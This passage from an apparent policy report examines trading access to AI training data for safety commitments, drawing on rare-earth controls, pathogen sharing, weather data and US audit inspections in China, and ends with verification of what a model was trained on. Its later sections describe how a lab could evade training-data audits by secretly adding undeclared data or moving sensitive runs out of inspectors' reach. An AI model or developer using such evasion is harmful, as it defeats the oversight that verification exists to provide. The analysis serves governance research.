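- The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year "in return", in the words of *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a law firm's summary.
- Washington also dropped the threatened tariff and paused some existing ones for another year, according to the White House account in Fortune (2025).

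China suspended the controls only 29 days after announcing them, before several had taken effect, so it gave up very little. The United States also gave up a rule it had just written.

China also maintained the threat of restricting exports. Other restrictions on critical minerals stayed in force, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, and the suspension had an end date. On 9 November 2026, Beijing extended it only until 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a broader trade deal (Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026)). Two weeks later, it gave a similar two-month extension to its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a ban on exports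 to American military users remained in place throughout.

Short extensions suit a supplier whose buyers use up its goods. Carmakers use up their magnets and have to buy more within weeks, so every deadline renews the threat to the United States. A data holder could imitate China's two-month renewals only with data whose loss would hurt the recipient within two months, and very little data meets that condition.

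Both sides in the rare-earth exchange also bargained with trade restrictions, and each could easily check whether the other had kept its word by seeing whether exporters got their licences. It is much harder to check whether a country has kept a promise about AI training.

### American rules on data

The United States already restricts exports of some data. In February 2024, President Biden signed Executive Order 14117, which declared it a national security threat for "countries of concern" to acquire Americans' personal data in bulk. The six countries of concern include China and Russia. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. As Dagher notes, the order warned that such data could help create and improve AI.

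The Justice Department carried out the order through a regulation called the Data Security Program, most of which took effect in April 2025. The regulation defines "bulk" by the number of people or devices that the data covers:

| Type of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
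| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |

Removing names doesn't exempt a dataset. A company cannot sell data above these limits to a Chinese buyer, and its sales contracts with buyers in most other countries must forbid resale to a country of concern. Some other dealings, such as hiring a Chinese-owned supplier that would see the data, are legal if the company follows required security measures.

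The rule treats a licence to access data much like a sale. If the United States were country A in the patient-records example and China were country B, the rule would probably prohibit the whole arrangement, even though no copy of the records would leave the building. However, the Justice Department can license transactions that the rule otherwise forbids. The government could therefore legally grant China access on conditions, but it doesn't seem to have offered China a licence in exchange for anything.

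Most expert training data falls outside the program because the rule excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", even when the data is a trade secret. For example, a simulated trading terminal isn't covered because it contains no real person's records. Dagher writes that, as a result, virtually no laws govern what American data vendors sell to Chinese AI companies.

### Dagher's proposal to include training data

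Dagher wants the president to sign a new order under IEEPA declaring an emergency over the supply of AI development services to countries of concern. The Justice Department would then write a rule covering categories such as training environments and worked examples of expert reasoning, and update the categories as the technology changed. Vendors could not sell to Chinese developers on a government list. For all other sales, they would have to follow a know-your-customer rule, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs.

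The two main legal obstacles to restricting data are the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Berman Amendment, which prevents a president from using IEEPA to regulate trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020, two federal courts blocked Trump's attempts to restrict TikTok under IEEPA, partly because the Berman Amendment covers materials that users share on the app.

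Dagher proposes regulating a service instead of information. The rule would cover data that a vendor makes to a customer's specification, but not datasets or environments open to the general public. The Justice Department's existing program is based on the same distinction. Treasury's sanctions regulations also offer some support, since they have long excluded from the exemption any material that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal.

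This works better for custom projects than for standard packages. A vendor that builds an environment to order for Alibaba is clearly providing a service, but one that sells copies of an existing environment to several labs looks more like a publisher, even if the general public can't buy one. This limits the proposal, because standard packages appear to be a large part of what Chinese labs gain from American vendors.

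Dagher also answers the objection that data is too hard to control. The vendors have only a few customers, all well known, so checking those customers is practical. Under existing law, whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected for IEEPA violations, and the vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who might report a violation. Smugglers also evade the controls on chips, but people don't generally treat this as a reason to export the best chips to China freely.

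These are good answers if the aim is to raise China's costs, which is all that Dagher claims for the proposal. Whistleblowers might be less useful than they sound, because a contractor who grades legal memos for Mercor rarely knows which lab will buy the results. A ban would also give Chinese data companies the customers they need in order to improve.

Dagher proposes denying Chinese labs the data and mentions no terms on which the United States would lift the ban. The ban could still be a step towards making access conditional. Chinese labs can now buy the data without promising anything, so the United States cannot offer access in return for commitments. It would have to restrict sales first and then offer licences to labs that accepted inspection. But people who supported the ban because it kept China behind would presumably object to the licences.

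### Chinese rules on data

China has restricted data exports for longer and more broadly. Its Data Security Law of 2021 gives special protection to "important data" and stricter protection to "core data", which bears on national security, vital parts of the economy or other major public interests. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it sends important data, or personal data on more than a million people, abroad. The law also allows China to retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in data and related technology, so a ban like Dagher's might well lead China to impose its own.

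In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about tighter export controls. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises the ideas, which included limits on sending training data abroad and on letting foreigners download the weights of the most advanced models. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes the data limits more narrowly, as covering "key data" for training. Companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad.

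On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need permission to export restricted ones.

The draft would restrict exports of AI models rather than the data used to train them. It would prohibit exports of large models that provide services after being trained on China's core data, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) ("Two ministries plan to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power"). The English version in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) refers more loosely to the core technologies of models trained with "national key sensitive data". Exports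 of models trained on important data would need permission. According to 玉渊谭天, both rules would apply to models of any size.

China's rule is a clever answer to the problem that a model keeps what it has learned. Ukraine similarly requires an export permit for models trained on its battlefield footage. Chinese regulators can enforce their rule much more easily against a Chinese lab, whose engineers they can question about what went into a model, than against a foreign lab that obtained the data and trained elsewhere.

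南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) ("China's 'AI ban' shakes the world") reports that the draft would also restrict core model technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's top ten. The United States had chosen the same 10²⁶ threshold for model weights and then abandoned it.

The new rules exempt technology already in the public domain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but its weights are free to download, so the rules hardly affect it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would not be exempt. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and APIs, because the ministry told reporters that such use does not count as a technology export. An American lab could therefore still train its own model on a restricted model's answers, a method called distillation.

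Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministries don't seem to have published a final version by early December, and in the meantime companies must register any export of the listed technologies. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone ahead with their open releases and overseas licences. The ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told the press that it showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might retaliate (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026)).

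The catalogue has already served as leverage once. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts that in August 2020, three weeks after Trump issued an executive order against a Chinese app company, the ministry added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm, and Beijing could ask for something in return. The new draft would require permission in many more cases. But this gives Beijing leverage only if foreigners want what the permissions cover, and American labs have shown little interest in Chinese training data, though robot data is the most likely exception.

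### When a chokepoint gives power

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a general account of when control over a supply gives a state power. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each newcomer connects where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

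Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, EU law forced it to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks. This conditional threat, along with an oil embargo and American sanctions, helped bring Iran to the nuclear deal of 2015, and most of the banks regained access early the next year. In 2018, the United States left the deal even though inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and SWIFT cut off Iranian banks again. This is an example of a high *u* for any government considering whether to trade a safety promise for access.

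SWIFT is hard to replace because a payment network with few members is nearly useless. Where a substitute needs only money and time, a threat encourages the target to build one. Suppose each cut-off costs a country 100 before the two sides settle, and its own supply would cost 150 to build. If it sees a 1% chance of a cut-off each year, it expects to lose 10 over a decade and doesn't build. If one cut-off raises its estimate to 20% a year, it expects to lose 200 and starts building. In general, a country that looks *n* years ahead and sees a yearly chance *r* of a cut-off costing *K* builds its own supply, at cost *C*, when

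*n* × *r* × *K* > *C*.

A country that restricts exports can keep much of its leverage for years while buyers find other sources, as China did with rare earths. After China interrupted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer and reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. American control of encryption was far easier to end, since two programmers in Australia could do it in their spare time.

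Chinese researchers who study export controls propose that a technology should pass three tests before China restricts it, according to a summary on the site Personal Learnings. The technology must be important, with China in the lead; it must be mature and hard for others to replace; and the controls must not cost China too much. In a pilot, the researchers identified 63 candidate technologies, but they lacked the time and data to assess how replaceable each one was or what a control would cost, which determine whether a chokepoint is real.

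The American market for expert data is dominated by a few companies, but it is a weaker chokepoint than that concentration suggests because no network effect holds customers there. A bank wants to be on SWIFT because other banks are, whereas a lab gains nothing when its competitors use the same data vendor, and some labs pay extra for exclusive data.

With data, the United States may gain more from observing Chinese labs' purchases (the panopticon effect) than from blocking them (the chokepoint effect). An American vendor that sells to a Chinese lab learns what the lab wants its models to do and where they still fail. A ban would cut off this information about Chinese progress and shift the orders to Chinese vendors.

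A ban would also weaken as a bargaining tool with every month it lasted. Suppose Chinese labs would need a year to build good substitutes and would lose 100 units of value, spread evenly over that year. If Washington imposed the ban and then negotiated for nine months, lifting it would spare the labs only the remaining 25. Washington would do better to announce the ban and its terms together, with a starting date some months away, as China in effect did with several of its rare-earth controls. But Chinese labs could spend those months buying as much data as possible, and training tasks are easier to stockpile than magnets because they fit on a few hard drives and aren't used up.

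## Agreements that traded access to data for obligations

In a few areas, governments have agreed in writing what a recipient must do to keep its access, whereas a government that bans exports may never say what would end the ban. These agreements cover influenza viruses, weather data and the papers of Chinese companies' auditors. The agreement on auditors' papers is the closest to an AI safety agreement.

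Conditional access requires a stated obligation and a data holder that can still withhold something if the recipient breaks that obligation. Open sharing, as with the Protein Data Bank, imposes no such obligation, and after a one-off sale the seller has nothing left to withhold.

Suppose a year's data is worth 120 to a recipient that has promised to admit inspectors. If the holder delivers all of it in January, the recipient still has all the data if it turns the inspectors away at the end of March. If the holder delivers a twelfth each month, the recipient would lose the nine remaining deliveries, worth 90 in total. Both contracts can forbid the same conduct, but only monthly delivery lets the holder respond to a breach without going to court, by withholding the remaining data.

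The table asks the same four questions of each arrangement.

| Question | Influenza viruses | Weather data | Company audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the holder withhold? | Virus samples | Detailed observations and forecasts | Trading on American stock exchanges |
| What did it obtain? | Promises of vaccines, medicines or licences, and yearly payments | Limits on commercial resale | Access to audit papers and staff |
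| Who controlled access? | Countries where the virus circulated, and the laboratories they supplied | Each national weather service | The US government |
| What follows a breach? | Arbitration, on terms both sides accept | The provider can stop supplying the conditional data | A trading ban after repeated obstruction |

### Influenza viruses

Since 1952, national laboratories have sent influenza samples to a network coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network identifies the strains that matter and passes them to vaccine manufacturers. For decades, countries supplied the samples free and without contracts, and manufacturers sold the vaccines to whoever could pay.

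Indonesia broke with this system in early 2007 and, apart from an occasional shipment, stopped sending samples. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than three-quarters of the Indonesians known to have caught it, and the government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesians would be unable to afford a vaccine made from their own virus.

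The refusal got other governments to negotiate, but reaching an agreement took four years. In the meantime, foreign laboratories had little way to tell whether the Indonesian virus was changing, and Indonesia risked getting vaccines that didn't match its own strains. Its leverage was also limited to that virus. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, manufacturers got samples from North America and didn't need Indonesia's. But rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, which made Indonesia's complaint more persuasive.

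WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It covers influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic, but not seasonal ones. Before a vaccine manufacturer receives samples from the WHO's network, it signs a standard contract with the WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. Two of the options are to donate at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it makes and to reserve at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. The others involve antiviral medicines and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. The manufacturer and the WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%.

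The vaccine commitments require companies to deliver doses as they make them. A company that promised 10% and made 50 million doses a month would hand over 5 million that month, instead of waiting until its richer customers had all they wanted. Companies that use the network also together pay half of its running costs, which the framework's designers estimated at about $28 million a year.

These are respectable commitments to obtain in exchange for virus samples, but the most important one is untested. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so no manufacturer has had to send doses abroad while its own government was demanding them. If a manufacturer refuses, the contract provides for binding arbitration on conditions that both sides accept. Arbitration might take months, and by then the WHO could no longer withhold the virus sample, because the manufacturer would already have used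 it to make the vaccine.

#### When a sequence replaces the sample

The framework's contracts depend on manufacturers needing a physical virus, but that need is declining. Laboratories can build a virus's genes from its genetic sequence, a text file that lists the genes' chemical letters in order. In spring 2013, Chinese scientists posted sequences of H7N9, a new bird flu, and researchers at the drug company Novartis and the J. Craig Venter Institute began making a vaccine virus before a physical sample had arrived from China. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the genome's publication in January 2020.

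The framework's definition of the materials it covers leaves out sequence data, so a company that works from a downloaded sequence can avoid signing the contract.

Even a ban on publishing sequences would leak, because viruses cross borders. Suppose a virus circulates in *n* countries and each independently has a probability *s* of withholding the sequence. The chance that a company can get it somewhere is

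*q* = 1 − *sⁿ*.

With ten countries that are each 80% likely to withhold it, *q* is about 89%. The cut-off loss, which had to exceed 40 in the earlier example without leaks, would now have to exceed roughly 370. Data that several countries hold has the same weakness, even when they would all rather keep it scarce.

Some databases attach conditions to genetic sequences. GISAID, which holds much of the world's influenza and coronavirus data, makes users identify themselves, credit the contributing laboratories and promise not to pass the data on. In March 2023, it suspended the accounts of several scientists after they analysed sequences from the Wuhan market linked to the first Covid-19 cases. GISAID said they had broken its terms, which they denied, and it later restored their access. The scientists had already downloaded and analysed the sequences when they were suspended, but losing access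 to sequences they might need later is serious for working virologists.

### The pathogen-sharing annex

Governments are now trying to extend the influenza bargain to other pathogens and to include genetic sequences in it. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output available to the WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that. But the agreement can't open for signature until governments finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), which is to set out who must share what and on what terms.

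Governments missed their first deadline for the annex. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that on 22 May 2026 the assembly gave negotiators another year and told them to develop legally binding contracts between the WHO and users, which leaves less room for voluntary promises. More than 80 states, many of them African, had submitted draft contracts in December 2025 that would impose obligations as soon as a user gets access. The EU and other industrialised countries objected that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow it down, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

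Two designs were under discussion in July. The African group wants countries to keep pathogen samples and raw data in their own national or regional institutions, with the WHO coordinating access. The EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases and offer several kinds of access. The proposals also differ over whether users must register and whether they may download raw data. The African design has much in common with training in place and with Ukraine's terms for its battlefield footage.

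Both designs would give each sample a permanent identifier that is also attached to any sequence made from it. Buder notes that the identifier creates no legal duty by itself. It lets people trace where a sequence came from, as long as they leave it attached. But if a company compared thousands of sequences and designed a vaccine against what they have in common, it would be hard to say which country's data the company had used. The problem is worse for an AI model trained on millions of sequences.

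Developing countries still want binding contracts. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September session called for them. At that session, governments moved closer on what should happen after a country detects a dangerous pathogen: it would assess the risk, notify the WHO, and release samples and sequences through designated institutions. They did not agree that countries would be legally required to do any of this, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

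A delegate from a developing country said that some developed countries want early access to pathogens that might cause only a regional emergency, but will promise vaccines and medicines only for a full pandemic. The delegate said developing countries would accept no duty to share until that changed. The negotiators removed a note that had left open whether to exclude influenza from the annex, so they may still have to decide how the annex fits with the 2011 framework. After the November session, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

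In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) argues that control over samples and data gives no reliable leverage, because countries share pathogens with many parties and manufacturers have other sources. Tracking who used which sequence may also be technically impractical, and restrictions would slow urgent research during a pandemic. Governments do have reliable leverage over whether a manufacturer may sell its product, so Love would attach the obligations to the authorisation and sale of vaccines, whatever data went into them.

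This argument seems right about sequences, though acting on it would shift power towards countries with large markets. A small country that discovers a new virus may be able to withhold the sample for a few weeks, but it can't put much pressure on a drug company by refusing to buy its vaccine.

The UN's Convention on Biological Diversity instead leaves sequence databases open and asks the companies that profit from them to pay into a common fund. *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision under the convention, reaffirms indicative rates of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A company with $5 billion in revenue and $1 billion in profit would pay $10 million at the profit rate or $5 million at the revenue rate. This approach has the advantage that nobody has to trace individual sequences. However, a company that pays nothing keeps its access, and the draft still asks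 governments what "direct and indirect use" of sequences means.

### Weather data

Weather data loses its usefulness faster than almost anything else that states exchange. A forecast for next week needs observations from most of the globe, and small errors in the starting conditions grow as the forecast runs. A country that received all its observations two days late would have to rely on a five-day forecast for a day that its neighbours could predict with a three-day one.

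During the Second World War, the warring states encrypted their weather reports or stopped publishing them. In October 1943, the crew of a German submarine secretly set up an automatic weather station in Labrador to replace a small part of the data Germany had lost. In peacetime, governments have exchanged weather observations for more than a century, now through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency.

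A dispute over money nearly broke up the exchange in the early 1990s. Several European governments expected their weather services to earn part of their budgets, and those services objected to private companies getting their data free through the exchange and then competing with them. The WMO settled the dispute in 1995 with Resolution 40, which divided the data into two categories. Members had to share "essential" data, including basic surface observations, balloon soundings and severe weather warnings, free and without restriction. They could attach conditions to "additional" data, mainly to stop companies from re-exporting it for commercial use. Researchers and teachers could use both kinds free for non-commercial work. If a recipient ignored the conditions, the provider could stop sending it the additional data.

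The WMO replaced this policy in October 2021 with one that also covers climate, water, the oceans, atmospheric composition and space weather. Members "shall" exchange "core" data free of charge and without restrictions, and "should" exchange "recommended" data, on which they can still set conditions. A separate UN-backed fund helps the poorest countries pay for weather stations that supply core data. This seems to work better than threatening to cut off data to countries that can't afford to share their own.

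The conditional exchange of weather data has become less important. The US government has long given away most of its weather data, and EU law now requires member states to publish much of theirs for free. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which used to sell some of the world's most valuable forecasts, opened its whole real-time catalogue in October 2025, though it still charges for guaranteed delivery. Conditions were also hard to enforce, because a forecasting model blends millions of observations and customers can't tell from the forecast whose observations were used.

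AI has made the old weather archives more useful, but forecasting still requires new observations. Google DeepMind trained its weather model, GraphCast, on 39 years of past weather data that anyone can download. To produce a forecast, GraphCast needs the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier. A country that lost its weather feed would keep the trained model but get almost nothing from it, whereas the owner of a model that reads medical scans could still use it after losing access to the training data.

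Governments agreed that nobody may withhold the most vital weather observations, even though, by the earlier reasoning about stocks and flows, current observations should give their holders a great deal of leverage. Governments depend on one another's data. Britain needs observations from the Atlantic and North America, and the United States needs them from the Pacific and Asia. A government that cut off another would damage its own forecasts if the other retaliated. Bad forecasts also kill people, including sailors and airline passengers of every nationality.

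An AI agreement could use the same division that meteorology does. The incident warnings that the United States and China have discussed resemble severe weather warnings, because each government wants to hear about a dangerous AI system even when the two are quarrelling over something else. Making those warnings a reward for good behaviour would be unwise. Conditions make more sense for commercially valuable data, because withholding it costs somebody money but puts nobody in danger.

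### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

An auditor is an accounting firm that checks whether a company's accounts are accurate. It keeps its evidence in working papers, which can include contracts, bank confirmations and interview notes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, reads samples of these papers to check the auditors' work. It inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade China blocked full inspections of firms there, mainly because it thought the papers might contain state secrets.

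The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 gave China a reason to allow PCAOB inspections. If the PCAOB found for three consecutive years, starting in 2021, that Chinese authorities were obstructing inspections, shares of companies that used the affected auditors could no longer be traded in the United States. Congress later shortened the period to two years. About 250 Chinese companies, together worth roughly $1 trillion, were trading on American exchanges around the end of 2022.

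The PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), issued that day, the board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors could see complete working papers, keep what they needed, and question anyone who had worked on an audit.

The Chinese regulator emphasized its own role more in its description. It said that the Americans would obtain papers through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Inspectors could view but not copy some sensitive details, such as personal information. The two descriptions are compatible, and the difference in emphasis probably made it easier for both governments to sign.

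#### The nine-week trial

The PCAOB tested the protocol before it withdrew its finding of obstruction. More than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September to November 2022, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. The firms learned of their selection only after the protocol was in place. The inspectors deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had previously barred them from inspecting, including those of large state-owned companies.

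The inspectors reviewed eight audits and thousands of pages. They added one of the eight after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. They asked for documents in two batches, halfway through and at the end, to see whether China would meet both deadlines, and it did. Separately, investigators gave the Chinese regulator a list of witnesses and finished taking their testimony on 11 November. On 15 December, the board voted to withdraw its finding, which removed the immediate threat of a trading ban.

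The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. inspections show unacceptable rates of problems*. A serious deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, which doesn't prove that the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB had said in December that the early findings resembled those from first inspections in other countries. Still, U.S. regulators could not have known about these deficiencies without access to the audit papers.

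The inspections then expanded. The two firms had audited companies that made up 40% of the relevant market value, and TMTPost's *US Regulator Finds Deficiencies in Chinese Audits by KPMG and PwC* quotes the PCAOB's chair as expecting to reach 99% by the end of 2023. Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount* reports that the second round covered audits of about a dozen companies, including Didi and NetEase. In November 2023, the PCAOB fined two PwC firms $7 million in total because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

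#### Whether access has lasted

The agreement has formally lasted four years. In a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, PCAOB acting chair George Botic said inspectors were in their fourth year of work in China and Hong Kong and had reported critical findings at every firm. The board doesn't seem to have declared any new obstruction since 2022.

American officials are less sure that they see everything they need. Botic counted about 70 mainland Chinese companies that had listed in the United States so far that year, most of which used auditors outside China. The PCAOB can inspect many of those auditors without Beijing's help, but a small audit firm in another country may know little about a factory in Henan. In February 2026, US Securities and Exchange Commission chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether competent auditors had robust access.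 Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, describes this as a response to suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement.

The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China in October 2026 and watched an inspection in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) ("PCAOB inspects audits in Shanghai as its chairman looks on") reported that this was the first such visit by a head of the board, that the Americans would not lower their standards, and that they regarded continued full access as essential. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as part of an effort to sustain the agreement under growing scrutiny from Washington. The inspections have outlasted several rounds of tariffs and export controls, which is a good sign.

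### Why the audit agreement has held

The United States offered China access to a market and received data in return, in the form of audit papers. Those papers served as evidence, much as training logs would in an AI agreement. The case shows that China will open sensitive commercial records to American inspectors in return for something it values, but it doesn't show that China would value access to data enough to do the same.

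Unlike training data, a stock exchange listing cannot be copied, has value only while it lasts, and can be ended by one government even if private vendors or third countries object. A trading ban that reduced the value of the listed companies by just 5% would have cost their owners $50 billion. That is a hundred times the $500 million that the six largest Chinese labs spend each year with American data companies, according to a disputed estimate. A one-off loss to shareholders and a year's purchases measure different things, but a negotiator could hardly expect to win as many concessions with data access as with stock listings.

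China's obligation was also unusually easy to check. It had promised to let inspectors see audit papers, so they would have noticed an open refusal at once, and *p*, the chance of detection and punishment, was close to one. Concealment would have been harder to notice, but the inspectors had a public list of companies and knew who had audited each one. Inspectors of AI training would have no such list, so a lab could show them every document they requested about the runs they knew of and still hide another run. Arms-control treaties address a similar gap by requiring states to exchange lists of their weapons and bases before inspections begin.

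Congress had also left officials little discretion. The PCAOB decided whether there was obstruction, and if it found any, the law required a ban after a set number of years. This made the threat more believable than one that a president could trade away for a tariff concession, though a firm deadline does not guarantee enforcement, as the repeated delays to the TikTok law showed. The same design gave China some confidence that compliance would be rewarded, and the board withdrew its finding within weeks of the inspectors gaining access.

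That confidence has since weakened. Even though China was complying with the audit agreement, Bessent said everything was on the table when asked during the tariff dispute of April 2025 about removing Chinese companies from American exchanges. Remarks like this raise *u*, the chance of losing access despite good behaviour. Chinese companies have responded by reducing their dependence on New York. Alibaba, for instance, made its Hong Kong listing a second primary listing in August 2024.

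The least encouraging detail for AI is that China moved some companies out of the inspectors' reach before they arrived. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing seems to have decided that some papers were too sensitive to show and that the companies could do without an American listing. Investors lost little, since a company that leaves the market can no longer defraud new shareholders there. Under an AI agreement, a government could similarly open its commercial labs to inspectors but move its most sensitive training into a military institute that has no use for the other side's data. Inspectors would then have good access only to the training runs that worried them least.

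## Checking what a model was trained on

Inspectors at an AI lab may have to check the lab's claim that it trained a model on certain data, such as examples that teach it to refuse dangerous requests, or its claim that it kept certain data out. In the patient-records example, A might open its records to B's medical labs on condition that B's army trains nothing on them. B would then have to show that its military models had learned nothing from the records.

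It is much harder for a lab to show that it kept a dataset out of training than to show that it used one. A lab can support a claim that it used a dataset by producing the data and pointing to the trace it left in the model. To support a claim that it didn't, the lab has to account for everything the model learned from, because any dataset missing from its list could be the forbidden one. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it would need a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one. Inspections therefore usually start from declarations, which give inspectors a limited number of items to check. Inspectors look separately for anything the declarations omit, which could be some of the data used in a declared training run or an entire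 run.

### Proof of training data

A proof of training data is a protocol by which an outside party checks which data a developer used to train a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea, partly because countries with militarily significant AI may not trust each other's claims. The simplest check would be to repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every lab would need as much compute as all the labs combined. The protocol instead repeats a few pieces of the run and applies cheaper tests to the rest:

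1. Before training, the developer computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every item of data. A public formula combines the hashes with a number the developer picks. The result, called a seed, fixes the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model and regularly saves a copy of its weights, called a checkpoint.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
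4. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks that the starting weights and the data order match it.
5. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the verifier tests a small sample of the data for signs that the model had just learned from it.
6. The verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment and looks for unusual jumps.
7. The verifier retrains suspicious segments, and perhaps a few random ones, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

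The seed stops a developer from training on one dataset and later presenting another that fits the same checkpoints. Changing a single item of data changes the seed, which reshuffles the order of the entire dataset, so the developer could only guess at a second dataset that fits.

The sampling test in step 5 relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on data it has just learned from. If loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, then the memorisation of an item *d* at a checkpoint *W* is

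*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-back data − loss on *d*.

If the model's average loss is 3.2 on held-back pages and 3.0 on a page from the training data, *M* is 0.2 for that page. Choi and colleagues found that *M* was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the data, and then fell. A checkpoint that a developer has invented doesn't show this peak.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined public checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 1 billion parameters. The peak was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging because inspectors would want to use the method on models much larger than these.

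Choi and colleagues then simulated several kinds of false report. The tests exposed a record that joined two separate training runs and another with artificial checkpoints. The tests also worked well when the developer claimed to have used data it had skipped, because a sample of 1% of the data was enough to reveal even small omissions.

Undeclared additions were harder to find. In one simulation, the developer secretly added computer code equal to 5% of a segment's data. The memorisation test found nothing, because the verifier can test only data it knows about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining on the declared data did not reproduce the next checkpoint. The protocol is therefore good at confirming that a developer used certain data, but less good at confirming that it used nothing else.

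The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used in training, not counting retraining. Suppose a run has 100 segments and the verifier retrains ten at random. If half the segments contain hidden data, the verifier will miss all of them less than once in a thousand audits. If only one does, the verifier will find it 10% of the time. Raising that to 90% would mean retraining 90 segments, which takes nearly as much compute as the original run. The jump in the weights may show which segment to retrain, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. In the earlier inequality, a *p* of 10% means that the cut-off loss has to be more than ten times what the recipient gains by cheating.

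The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Nobody knows in advance what those attempts will be, so the developer can't fix the order of the data before training starts. This is a serious gap, because the training environments that Chinese labs buy from American vendors are used for reinforcement learning. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and the developer has to hand over its data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues leave to later work the problem of keeping these confidential.

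### Methods from 2026

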